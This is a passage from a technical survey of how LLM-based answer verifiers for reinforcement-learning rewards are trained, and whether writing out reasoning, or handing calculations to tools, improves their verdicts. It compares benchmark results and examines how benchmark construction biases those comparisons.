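On the 456 cases, these percentages correspond to 79 errors for Seed-Verifier and 3 for Seed-Thinking-Verifier. This is the most striking result in favour of reasoning, but ByteDance chose the cases because Seed-Verifier couldn't judge them stably, so the gap of almost 17 points is not an estimate of what reasoning adds on ordinary answers. The training examples are a better guide to that. The difference on them is probably about one point, although models tend to be more accurate on examples they have trained on than on new ones.

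Judging from the 456 cases, most of the doubtful pairs had a definite answer that a verifier could work out. If the difficulty had been vague questions or faulty references, reasoning would not have produced 99.3% agreement with the human labels.

ByteDance considered the reasoning worth the substantial computation it required because it regarded precise rewards as crucial. It also claims that reasoning makes a verifier harder to exploit. But it still used Seed-Verifier, which gives a verdict without reasoning, to select responses for an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned from examples of good reasoning. It also made some answers easier to verify by altering mathematics problems so that their answers are whole numbers.

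### A small verifier that reasons

A small verifier can reason too. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained General-Verifier, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on candidate answers and verdicts that Google's Gemini 2.0 had produced. They needed a verifier for reinforcement learning on about 230,000 questions from many subjects, and judged that a leading model such as Gemini 2.0 would be too expensive.

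General-Verifier reads the question *q*, the reference answer *g* and a short answer *s*, which a program has already extracted from the response. It then generates an output *y* with probability *P*(*y* | *q*, *g*, *s*), in this order:

*y* = reasoning, separator, label

The label is "true" or "false". The answer has already been extracted, so the reasoning only concerns whether *s* and *g* are equivalent answers to *q*.

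Ma and colleagues give three examples in which General-Verifier correctly accepts an answer that a rule-based verifier rejects. In one, the reference for the work done in pushing a box is 4.9 J and the answer is 4.9 N·m, which is equal because a joule is a newton-metre. In another, the reference for two partial pressures is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the answer gives 30.0 and 26.32 torr in a full sentence. The third answer describes a line in space by its three coordinate formulas but leaves out the labels *x*, *y* and *z*.

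These are good examples of what rules miss, but none of them requires a derivation. A network that has learned what a joule is can probably accept 4.9 N·m immediately. Ma and colleagues found that General-Verifier agreed closely with Gemini 2.0 and was far better than rules, but this doesn't show that the model needs its written reasoning. To show this, they would have to compare it with a model trained on the same verdicts to output only the label.

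### Training a verifier to reason briefly

*SCI-Verifier*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, includes such a comparison. It trains verifiers with 4B and 8B parameters from Qwen3 base models in two stages.

In the first stage, larger models wrote judgments of responses, and the researchers kept those that reached the correct verdict. For models with a thinking mode, they discarded the thinking and kept only the concluding summary. For other models, they removed judgments that were too long or poorly structured. They then fine-tuned the small models on what was left. This trains a model to produce the reasoning *z* and the verdict *v* together, which raises *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*v* | *x*, *z*), whereas fine-tuning on bare verdicts raises only *p*(*v* | *x*).

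The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verifier writes several judgments of the same response, and each gets a reward *R* = *A* + *P*. The first part, *A*, is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second part, *P*, is a penalty for length. If *n* is the length of the judgment in tokens, *L* the length up to which there is no penalty, *B* the size of a buffer zone and *λ* the weight of the penalty, then:

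- *P* = 0 if *n* ≤ *L*
- *P* = −*λ*(*n* − *L*)/*B* if *L* < *n* ≤ *L* + *B*

A correct judgment that runs halfway through the buffer therefore earns 1 − *λ*/2. For judgments beyond the buffer, the 2025 preprint sets the penalty to minus infinity, while a summary of the conference version of *SCI-Verifier* gives −*λ*. The finite value makes more sense, because training compares each reward with the average for the group:

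advantage = (*R* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the verifier writes four short judgments, three of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct judgment has an advantage of about 0.58 and becomes more likely, while the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73 and becomes less likely. If all four are correct and short, their rewards are equal and the verifier learns nothing from comparing them, so the method filters out examples that are too easy or too hard. The researchers also used equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so that the verifier couldn't earn more reward by favouring the more common label.

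Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning alone, and reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model worked poorly. Fine-tuning on the full reasoning, without filtering for length, made the judgments much longer but no more accurate.

### The same model with and without reasoning

The first of two tests of reasoning in *SCI-Verifier* had existing models of different sizes judge responses from VerifierBench and the hard part of VerifyBench (unrelated to Li and colleagues' benchmark of the same name). Each model judged the responses twice, once giving only a verdict and once reasoning first. The paper reports that reasoning consistently raised accuracy and calls the gains substantial.

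Chen and colleagues found almost no difference when they did the same with GPT-4o, but the responses they tested were much easier to judge than VerifierBench's, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

In the second test, the researchers trained verifiers on the same data with and without reasoning. The version without reasoning was faster but substantially less accurate. This answers a possible objection to the first test, that general-purpose models do badly without reasoning only because they haven't been trained to give verdicts that way. The comparison may still favour reasoning somewhat, because the reasoning version could also learn from explanations written by larger models.

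In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report an even larger effect on a related task, judging whether a document supports a claim. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 24,100 examples to write a short, structured rationale and then a verdict. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims, for which guessing would score 50%. The model scored 78.1%, slightly above the 77.4% scored by MiniCheck-7B, a verifier seven times its size. Without the reasoning step, the smaller model's score fell to 57.5%.

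That fall may overstate the benefit of reasoning. A model trained to write a rationale first may do badly without one because it had no training in judging directly. The task also differs from comparing two answers, since the verifier has to search a document for evidence and may have to combine several passages.

There is also evidence in the other direction. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on both direct and reasoned judgments. Feng and colleagues tested it in both modes on the VerifyBench mentioned above, its hard part, and SCI-VerifyBench, which the SCI-Verifier researchers created.

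| Verifier | Verdict | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, hard part | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-7B | bare | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | reasoned | 93.5% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | bare | 96.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | reasoned | 95.9% | 86.5% | 85.5% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons, by as much as 2.6 points on the hard part of VerifyBench, and raised it in only one, by 0.2 points. These results are difficult to reconcile with the claim that reasoning reliably helps on hard cases.

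The difference may lie in how the verifiers learned to reason. CompassVerifier learned by imitating written judgments, while SCI-Verifier and Seed-Thinking-Verifier were also rewarded for reaching the right verdict through their own reasoning. Imitation can teach a model to write plausible explanations without making them accurate. If this explains the difference, a developer can't expect better verdicts just from asking a specialised verifier to explain itself first, but may get them by rewarding correct verdicts when training it to reason. None of the published comparisons covered here tested this explanation.

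### SCI-Verifier's overall scores

*SCI-Verifier* compares its finished verifiers with other models on SCI-VerifyBench, which has 2,500 responses to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general knowledge. The researchers favoured responses on which models had disagreed, and included rewritten answers to test equivalence. They also tested the models on VerifierBench and the hard part of VerifyBench.

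| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoned | 74.52% | 85.55% | 84.40% |
| xVerify-8B, bare | 75.16% | 78.03% | 83.20% |
| GPT-5, reasoned | 84.92% | 91.80% | 90.40% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B, reasoned | 85.40% | 92.37% | 88.90% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B, reasoned | 86.28% | 93.01% | 90.30% |

SCI-Verifier-8B beats xVerify-8B, a model of the same size that gives only a verdict, by 11 points on SCI-VerifyBench. It also beats GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, by 34 responses out of 2,500. On the hard part of VerifyBench, GPT-5 is ahead by one response out of 1,000.

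Reasoning can't explain all of the lead over xVerify. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model without special training, reasons at length before it judges, but it scores slightly below xVerify-8B on SCI-VerifyBench. SCI-Verifier-8B, from the same model family, scores almost 12 points higher than Qwen3-8B, but it also had the advantage of training on data that the researchers prepared in the same way as the benchmark. On the two outside benchmarks, where that advantage should be smaller, the best bare-verdict model, CompassVerifier-32B, scored 89.88% and 88.30%. SCI-Verifier-8B leads it by 3.1 and 2.0 points with a quarter of the parameters.

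Scores on SCI-VerifyBench also differ between versions of the paper. According to the summary of the conference version, SCI-Verifier-8B scores 92.72%, GPT-5 88.92% and xVerify-8B 80.16%. The order is the same, but SCI-Verifier's lead over GPT-5 grows from 1.4 to 3.8 points. Scores from different papers or versions are therefore not directly comparable, even for a benchmark with the same name.

The SCI-Verifier paper also tests whether the results depend on the prompt's wording, by replacing its own prompt with a version of xVerify's changed to allow reasoning. On the hard part of VerifyBench, SCI-Verifier-8B lost only 0.6 points, while a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 30B parameters fell from 88.7% to 75.4%. All the models could reason under both prompts, so SCI-Verifier's stability must come mostly from its training, not from reasoning alone.

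In *SCI-Verifier*, the researchers hope to use explicit reasoning to improve the model's implicit reasoning, so that it could eventually perform well without writing out detailed steps in uses that demand both accuracy and speed. The verifier would then give something like a bare verdict, with written reasoning used to train it.

### Handing the calculation to a program

A language model can still get a calculation wrong when it writes out the steps. In computing 7^23, it can make a mistake in any of the seven multiplications, and the later steps will then build on the error. Feng and colleagues note similar problems with matrices that have hundreds of entries and with formulas that require the values of physical constants, so they give the verifier a Python interpreter and a unit converter.

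CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B first decides whether a comparison needs a tool. If it does, the verifier writes code or a conversion request, a separate program runs it and returns the result, and the verifier then gives its verdict. To compute 7^23, for example, it can write one line of Python instead of working through the multiplications. A verifier that outputs only a verdict can't do this because it has no chance to write the request. This supports letting a verifier write something before it judges, even if it writes code rather than an explanation.

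To teach the verifier to use the tools well, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 29,339 examples of successful tool use, then applied reinforcement learning. The reward for a correct verdict was 1.5 if the verifier used a tool and 1 if it didn't. The reward for a wrong verdict was 0 if it used a tool and −0.5 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of verdicts that involved a tool from 76.9% after fine-tuning to 90.0%.

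The researchers also trained two verifiers that give only a verdict, which allows a comparison within the same project.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, hard part | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-4B, bare | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| CoSineVerifier-32B, bare | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, reasoning and tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |

The 4B model with tools beats the bare 4B model by 0.9 points on VerifyBench, 6.5 points on its hard part and 3.8 points on SCI-VerifyBench. It also beats the bare model eight times its size, though its lead on the hard part of VerifyBench shrinks to 1.9 points. The two 4B models started from different versions of Qwen3 and trained on different examples, so the tools and the reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Still, as expected from the argument for derivation, the gain is small on ordinary comparisons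 and larger on the benchmarks with more difficult equivalences.

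## Which kinds of answer need working out

The two sides first disagree about whether a verifier can recognise at once that two answers are equivalent or has to work it out. Each view is right for some answers. A verifier can recognise a matching option letter at once, but comparing two long formulas may take several steps of algebra, each depending on the one before.

### What a single pass can compute

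A language model produces each token with one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, each building on the output of the layer below. Longer answers give every layer more to process in parallel, but they don't add layers. A verifier that gives only a verdict therefore has no more consecutive steps for checking an answer like 7^23 than for checking an option letter. Writing out its reasoning first removes this limit, because each token it writes adds another pass that can use the results already written.

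He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a theorem. They model a forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth and define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach:

ceiling = max over *C* of *P*(*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*))

Here *x* is a random input, *y*(*x*) is the right answer to it, and *C* ranges over all circuits up to a given depth and size. They prove that a model can't score above the ceiling without its written reasoning, however it was trained. Replacing the reasoning with filler text doesn't help, and neither does reasoning of a fixed length, because a fixed number of passes still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. If a task has a low ceiling, the reasoning has to grow with the input.

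The main test task is to combine a list of rotations. An icosahedron has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same, and performing several in a row always has the same effect as one of the 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. Those that wrote down only some of the results did no better than guessing. Without writing anything down, a two-layer model kept track of about the first 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110.

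This difficulty remains even when the verifier has a reference answer. Suppose a response leaves its answer as a long list of rotations, and the reference names the single rotation they combine to. If a verifier could always judge such pairs correctly without reasoning first, running it 60 times, once with each possible rotation as the reference, would reveal the answer, because it would accept only the correct rotation. This procedure would exceed the ceiling using a fixed number of passes, which the theorem rules out.

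The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the text grows at most polynomially with the input size *n*, and that the network calculates with a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Its limit applies only to inputs that are long enough, and how long depends on the depth of the network. For the rotations, the limit also depends on the widely held conjecture that circuits of fixed depth can't do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a real verifier, with dozens of layers, can judge a particular pair of short formulas in one pass. Nor does it rule out computing 7^23 in one pass, since circuits of this type can in principle multiply many whole numbers at once.

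Real models fall well short of what the theory allows. He et al. gave the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with 4B to 32B parameters. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations, where guessing scores 1.7%. They did as badly on two easier versions of the task whose ceiling is 100%. With full reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached 62% on lists of four. In practice, whether a verifier needs to reason depends on which comparisons it has learned to make in one pass, and that probably depends on how familiar they are as well as on how many steps they take.

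### From option letters to long sequences

The common answer types differ in how much work the comparison takes, roughly in this order.

| Answer type | Reference | Response | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | C | "The answer is (C)" | Find the letter |
| Name or date | 4 July 1776 | July 4th, 1776 | Recognise two ways of writing the same date |
| Number with a unit | 1.5 hours | 90 minutes | Recall a conversion factor and multiply |
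| Formula | *x*²/(*x* + 1) | *x* − 1 + 1/(*x* + 1) | Carry out several steps of algebra in order |
| Several parts | 0.5; 1.5 hours; C | 1/2; 90 minutes; C | Pair up the parts and judge each pair |
| Long sequence | 17 words in alphabetical order | The same words with two swapped | Check every position |

He et al. expect one pass to be enough for classification and extraction, which covers option letters and most names and dates. Long sequences take more work, but most of it can happen in parallel. A network can compare all 17 positions at once and then check whether any failed, so a longer list doesn't require more consecutive steps. The verifier may still overlook a mismatch. In the word list, which comes from VerifierBench, the response's only mistake is putting "octennial" before "ocean". Writing the two lists side by side might help a verifier catch this, but only by making it attend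 to each word in turn.

The argument from limited depth is therefore strongest for formulas, and for numbers that a response leaves as unevaluated expressions.

### A formula worked through

Take the formulas in the table. To compare them by algebra, the verifier puts the response over the common denominator *x* + 1:

*x* − 1 + 1/(*x* + 1) = ((*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) + 1)/(*x* + 1) = (*x*² − 1 + 1)/(*x* + 1) = *x*²/(*x* + 1)

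The response and the reference are equal. Suppose another response has a minus sign in place of the last plus, giving *x* − 1 − 1/(*x* + 1). The same steps lead to (*x*² − 2)/(*x* + 1), which is wrong. The two responses differ by one character, and neither looks much like the reference. A verifier that judges by appearance will probably give both the same verdict and so be wrong about one.

Substitution separates them faster. At *x* = 1 the reference is 1/2, the correct response is 0 + 1/2 and the wrong one is 0 − 1/2. But a wrong response can match the reference at convenient values. The response *x*/(*x* + 1) agrees with it at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the error shows only at another value such as *x* = 2, where the reference is 4/3 and the response is 2/3. Three values are enough for this family of formulas, because each formula is a polynomial of degree two or less divided by *x*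 + 1, and two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than two points. The correct response matches the reference at 0, 1 and 2, with values 0, 1/2 and 4/3, so they are equal everywhere.

Many formula pairs don't need working out. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of matching answers that a symbolic checker failed to recognise. In one, the reference is −4*n*i and the response is −4i*n*. In another, both answers are the same infinite product, but one calls the index *n* and the other calls it *m*. A person sees these matches immediately, and a trained network probably can too. Formula pairs therefore include both matches that a verifier can recognise and matches that it has to derive.

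### VerifierBench by answer type

Liu and colleagues break down their VerifierBench results by answer type, with every verifier giving its verdict directly. The table compares GPT-4o with CompassVerifier-32B.

| Answer type | Responses | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o F1 | CompassVerifier-32B accuracy | CompassVerifier-32B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 80.0% | 81.9 | 96.2% | 97.0 |
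| Yes or no | 46 | 65.2% | 63.6 | 95.7% | 95.8 |
| Short text | 354 | 79.7% | 54.4 | 88.4% | 79.8 |
| Number | 434 | 63.6% | 29.5 | 80.9% | 74.7 |
| Formula | 343 | 67.2% | 11.0 | 79.9% | 71.4 |
| Several parts | 281 | 63.7% | 37.0 | 93.6% | 89.2 |
| Sequence | 468 | 86.8% | 35.4 | 93.2% | 74.6 |

GPT-4o's F1 of 11.0 on formulas is much worse than its accuracy suggests. The two scores imply that it accepted only about 7 of the correct formulas. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86, so GPT-4o must have rejected at least 79 correct formulas. It evidently tended to reject formulas whose match to the reference wasn't immediately apparent. xVerify-8B, which Chen and colleagues trained on more ordinary benchmark answers, also does far worse on formulas, with an F1 of 24.8, than on multiple choice, where its F1 is 94.0.

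The F1 scores are less suited to comparing answer types, because F1 depends on the share of responses that are right. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% of the multiple-choice responses are right, but at most 17% of the sequence responses are. A verifier that accepted everything would therefore have an F1 of at least 75 on multiple choice and at most 29 on sequences, so part of CompassVerifier-32B's drop from 97.0 to 74.6 reflects the mix of responses. The high accuracy on sequences is also misleading, since a verifier could reach at least 83% by rejecting every response.

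The effect of training differs by answer type. On answers with several parts, CompassVerifier-32B has an F1 of 89.2, compared with GPT-4o's 37.0, which suggests that a network can learn to pair up the parts and judge them in one pass. It is still least accurate on formulas and numbers, at about 80%. This would be expected if some of these pairs need more consecutive steps than a model can carry out when it gives only a verdict. But one of the benchmark's numerical cases only requires comparing √8 with 2√2, so a single pass must be enough for some of them.

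These results show where verdicts given without reasoning are wrong, but not that reasoning would correct them. The benchmark consists mostly of responses on which DeepSeek-V3 gave different verdicts under different prompts, even though it reasoned first.

### Rewritten answers and GPT-5

Reasoning is not enough to judge the hardest equivalences reliably. In each of the five subjects in SCI-VerifyBench, 150 of the 500 responses are rewritten answers. *SCI-Verifier* used language models to produce them by transformations such as factoring an expression, converting units or expanding a function as a series. GPT-5 could reason before judging, but it scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in both mathematics and physics. On all 500 responses, it scored 82.6% in mathematics and 74.6% in physics. If both sets of figures cover the same rewritten answers, GPT-5 must have judged about 97% of the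 ordinary mathematics responses correctly, and at least 85% of the physics ones.

Guessing would score about 50% on a question with two possible verdicts. A score below that suggests that GPT-5 disagreed with the labels mainly because it applied a systematically different standard of equivalence, rather than because it made random slips in algebra. The researchers' instructions for rewriting answers also suggest this, because they list the approximation *x* − *x*³/3! as an equivalent form of sin *x*. At *x* = 0.1 the two agree to six decimal places, but at *x* = 2 the approximation gives 0.67 and the sine is 0.91. A verifier that calculates carefully will therefore reject this pair, though one that tests only small values will accept it.

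At least two experts labelled each response, and they counted answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other. It isn't clear how they treated approximations. The researchers also favoured disputed cases, which would lower any model's score. Their own verifiers did much better on the rewritten answers, but they could have learned the experts' convention from their training data as well as the algebra.

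Verdicts from a reasoning model can contradict each other. Aggarwal and colleagues had OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solve each of their problems eight times and then compare the eight answers in pairs. Sometimes it judged that answer 1 matched answer 2 and answer 2 matched answer 3, but that answer 1 did not match answer 3. Equivalence is transitive, so at least one of the three verdicts was wrong. The researchers added a step that checks each match against the other answers and discards it if too many of them conflict with it.

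### When the question's rules decide

Sometimes the calculation is easy but leads to the wrong verdict. If the question is to simplify 2/4, the response 2/4 equals the reference, 1/2, but Liu and colleagues would reject it as unsimplified. By contrast, a grading prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists 2/4 and 1/2 as equivalent and makes no exception for simplification problems. A verifier that follows this prompt would probably accept 2/4, even though the response only copies the fraction from the question.

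Substitution can also indicate a mismatch when both answers are right. If a question asks for an antiderivative of sin 2*x*, the reference may be −½ cos 2*x* and the response sin² *x*. At *x* = 0 these equal −½ and 0. But sin² *x* = ½ − ½ cos 2*x*, so the two differ only by a constant and have the same derivative. A verifier has to know what the question asks before it can choose the right calculation.

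Liu and colleagues' list of error patterns contains many rules of this kind:

- Two intervals don't match if one includes an endpoint that the other leaves out.
- If the question asks how much a quantity fell, 5 and −5 can both be right.
- If the reference lists several acceptable answers, one is enough, unless the question asks for all of them.
- A response to a question in several parts is wrong if it ends with the wrong number of answers.

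The last of these conflicts with another of their rules, which accepts a response that answers every part correctly in its reasoning but doesn't gather the answers at the end. A verifier can't resolve such a conflict by reasoning more.

When the answer is a number, the rule for matching is often about rounding. The verifier for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science olympiad problems, accepts 6.69 for 6.7, according to the prompt printed in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). The prompt doesn't include the question, so the verifier can't tell whether the question asked for two decimal places.

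Applying these rules takes little calculation, so the verifier has little need to reason before judging cases that depend on them. The exception is when writing out the question's requirements keeps the verifier from missing one.

### When the written steps do any work

In *To CoT or not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of language models answering questions with and without written reasoning. On average, reasoning added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models scored 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. In the researchers' own experiments on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. Reasoning helped mostly with carrying out calculations, which a symbolic solver did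 better.

This fits the case for reasoning about formulas and for handing calculations to a program. But the tasks involved solving problems, and comparing two answers to a mathematical question doesn't always require mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' test, reasoning gave GPT-4o almost no improvement on mathematics answers, presumably because few of the pairs required calculation.

Difficulty seems to matter as well as subject. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered models' written reasoning and checked whether their answers changed. The models still got easy tasks right, but on hard tasks they followed the written reasoning even when it was wrong. Difficulty here is relative to the model, so a small verifier may need to write out steps for a comparison that a large one can make without them. If verifiers behave the same way, an algebra mistake will be most likely to cause a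 wrong judgment on pairs they can't compare without working through the algebra.

Other studies look for the point at which a model settles on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts a model's final answer from its internal state, or by forcing it to answer early, and compares these predictions with what a second model can predict from the text so far. On MMLU, the final answer was predictable almost from the start, well before it was clear from the text. On harder questions, the answer became predictable from the internal state and from the text at the same time, which suggests that the model was working it out as it wrote.

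Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and measured its confidence in the answer it would then give. Usually a single sentence took the model from low confidence to its final answer, and the rest changed almost nothing, even where the model appeared to be checking its work. Google's Gemma 4 reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

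To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the turning point, and in 61% when they came before it and the model had only that part of the reasoning to go on. The researchers had left out problems that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so these figures describe cases where some reasoning was needed.

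Models do not always settle on an answer early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a 7B reasoning model on similar multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the model's final letter could be predicted 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% from always naming the most common letter. By the end of the reasoning, it could be predicted 91.5% of the time.

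A verifier could also settle on a verdict before it writes anything and then argue for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found something similar when models choose whether to call an external tool. They could often predict the choice from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that state to reverse the choice, the model's reasoning often justified the new choice. A verdict is also a choice between two options, but none of these studies examined verifiers that compare a response with a reference.

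Scalena and colleagues' method would work on such a verifier. A developer could cut off the verifier's reasoning after each sentence, force a verdict and record the probability of "correct". If that probability stayed close to its value before the first sentence, the verifier would have given the same result without reasoning. When the verifier compares 7^23 with a twenty-digit number, the probability should change sharply once it has written a digit that settles the comparison.

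## Whether the published comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning

Most of the published evidence compares the accuracy of a verifier that reasons with that of one that doesn't. The difference measures the effect of reasoning only if nothing else differs. But researchers often chose test cases in a way that favoured one side, changed the prompt along with the output format, or asked for a bare verdict without making sure they got one. Where the gain is only half a point, it could also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o test and the SCI-Verifier paper's tests with and without reasoning come closest to controlled comparisons, but neither is conclusive.

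### Cases chosen because one verifier struggled

The gap of 16.6 points between ByteDance's two verifiers in *Seed1.5-Thinking* comes from 456 cases on which Seed-Verifier, the one without reasoning, was unstable. What the gap means for ordinary use depends on how common such cases are. If they make up a share *h* of all responses, then:

overall gain = *h* × (gain on unstable cases) + (1 − *h*) × (gain on the rest)

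If the two verifiers are equally accurate outside the unstable cases, reasoning raises overall accuracy by 16.6 × *h* points, where *h* is the share of responses that are unstable. The gap on the training examples was roughly one point, which would put *h* at about 6%. That share is also consistent with Seed-Verifier's accuracy on those examples, which was above 98%. A verifier that is right on 82.7% of the unstable 6% and 99.3% of the rest is right 98.3% of the time overall. If unstable cases made up only 1% of responses, reasoning would add less than 0.2 points, and if they made up 20%, it would add 3.3.

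Choosing cases this way can produce a gap between two equally good verifiers. Suppose each is unstable on 6% of responses, with no overlap, and is right on 82.7% of its own unstable cases and 99.3% of the others. Their overall accuracy is the same, but a test on either verifier's unstable cases would put the other 16.6 points ahead. The training figures suggest that ByteDance's reasoning verifier is better, but the 456 cases can't be used to measure by how much. A balanced test would also include cases on which the reasoning verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

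### Benchmarks built from disagreements

Liu and colleagues kept 2,817 of 1,325,293 responses for VerifierBench. They first had three Qwen2.5 models, with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, judge the responses without reasoning, and removed those on which all three agreed. They then removed those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave consistent verdicts with reasoning.

The first filter limits the average accuracy of the three Qwen2.5 models to about 67%, because at most two of the three can be right when their verdicts on a response differ. They average 59.7% when answering directly. The limit is approximate, partly because Liu and colleagues added the rule-based checker Math-Verify as a fourth voter for three mathematics datasets, which make up 7% of the benchmark.

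A Qwen2.5 model will tend to gain from reasoning on VerifierBench even if reasoning is no more accurate in general, because the first filter selected responses that these models often misjudge without reasoning. The 27 points that fine-tuning added to the 32B model are also measured from an artificially low score. For DeepSeek-V3, the benchmark would instead understate the benefit of reasoning, since the second filter kept the responses on which its reasoned verdicts were inconsistent. The filters also removed every response that all three Qwen2.5 models misjudged in the same way, and reasoning might have corrected some of those verdicts.

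*SCI-Verifier* describes a similar filter for SCI-VerifyBench. Five models judged each response, and the researchers kept only the responses on which the models disagreed. At most four of the five can be right each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 80% if they repeat their verdicts in the final test. They average 76.0%. CompassVerifier-32B, one of the five, scores 78.0%. SCI-Verifier-8B, which was not used in the filtering, scores 8.3 points higher. Part of that lead may come from the filter, which would help explain why the lead shrinks to 2 or 3 points on the two outside benchmarks. Several models not used in the filtering also score below 80%, so the filter is not the only reason for low scores.

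That comparison is not between a verdict with reasoning and one without. CompassVerifier-32B wrote 212 tokens per response on SCI-VerifyBench, but exactly one on VerifierBench and on the hard part of VerifyBench.

Chen and colleagues did not select their test responses by disagreement, so their results should be closer to ordinary use. Their labels have a different weakness, since GPT-4o judged the responses, with reasoning, before people did. The annotation screen showed the question, the response, the correct answer and the range of possible answers, but apparently not GPT-4o's verdicts, which should have limited its influence on the annotators. The guidelines also include conventions that a verifier could not work out by reasoning, such as strict string matching for names, places and dates. If that rule is taken literally, a verifier that correctly recognizes "July 4th, 1776" and "4 July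 1776" as the same date would be marked wrong for accepting the pair.

### The same models in two papers

Several models appear in both Liu and colleagues' VerifierBench results and those in *SCI-Verifier*. The general-purpose models answered directly in the VerifierBench results and could reason in *SCI-Verifier*, which seems to allow a comparison of judging with and without reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B scored 66.6% on VerifierBench and 82.6% in *SCI-Verifier*, while Qwen3-8B scored 59.1% and 85.6%.

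However, the two sets of figures use different averages. Liu and colleagues give the four subject areas equal weight, although general reasoning has 1,151 responses and science only 379. The third column of the table shows their scores weighted by the number of responses.

| Verifier | Liu and colleagues, direct: equal weights | Direct: weighted by responses | *SCI-Verifier* | Format in *SCI-Verifier* |
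|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 82.6% | reasoned |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1% | 58.7% | 85.6% | reasoned |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.0% | 71.8% | 88.4% | reasoned |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8% | 78.7% | 78.0% | bare |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 84.5% | 82.4% | bare |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 86.7% | 85.6% | bare |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% | bare |

The four specialised verifiers serve as a check because they gave verdicts without reasoning in both papers. After weighting, their scores either stay the same or fall by at most 2.1 points from one paper to the other. The three general-purpose models gain between 17 and 27 points, so neither the averaging nor a difference in set-up that affects all the models can explain their rise.

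But the two prompts differed in more than reasoning. Liu and colleagues' direct prompt gives six fairly general criteria. The prompt in *SCI-Verifier* resembles one that Liu and colleagues wrote for reasoned judgments, and spells out more of the marking rules, including how to treat rounding, multi-part answers and incomplete responses. A model could do better with it because it has more information about what the annotators would accept. The direct prompt also contradicts itself, first requiring the letter A, B or C and then the word CORRECT, INCORRECT or INVALID, so some verdicts might have been hard for a program to read.

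Qwen3-8B's lower score may not come from judging without reasoning. Qwen3 models think before they reply unless the developer switches this off, and Liu and colleagues set the output limit to its maximum, so the model may have reasoned before giving its verdicts. The comparison is consistent with a large benefit from reasoning, but it can't separate that benefit from the effect of the prompt.

### How far a prompt can move the score

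Prompt wording alone can produce a difference almost as large as the 16.0-point gap between Qwen2.5-72B's two published scores on VerifierBench. The model's score on the hard part of VerifyBench fell 15.5 points, from 78.5% to 63.0%, when Liu and colleagues replaced their own prompt with that benchmark's standard one.

The full results of the prompt test in *SCI-Verifier*, where the other prompt is the modified version of xVerify's, cover eight verifiers.

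| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench: own prompt | Other prompt | VerifyBench, hard part: own prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 78.2% | 76.7% | 88.7% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.3% | 78.1% | 85.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.6% | 77.0% | 86.8% | 81.0% |
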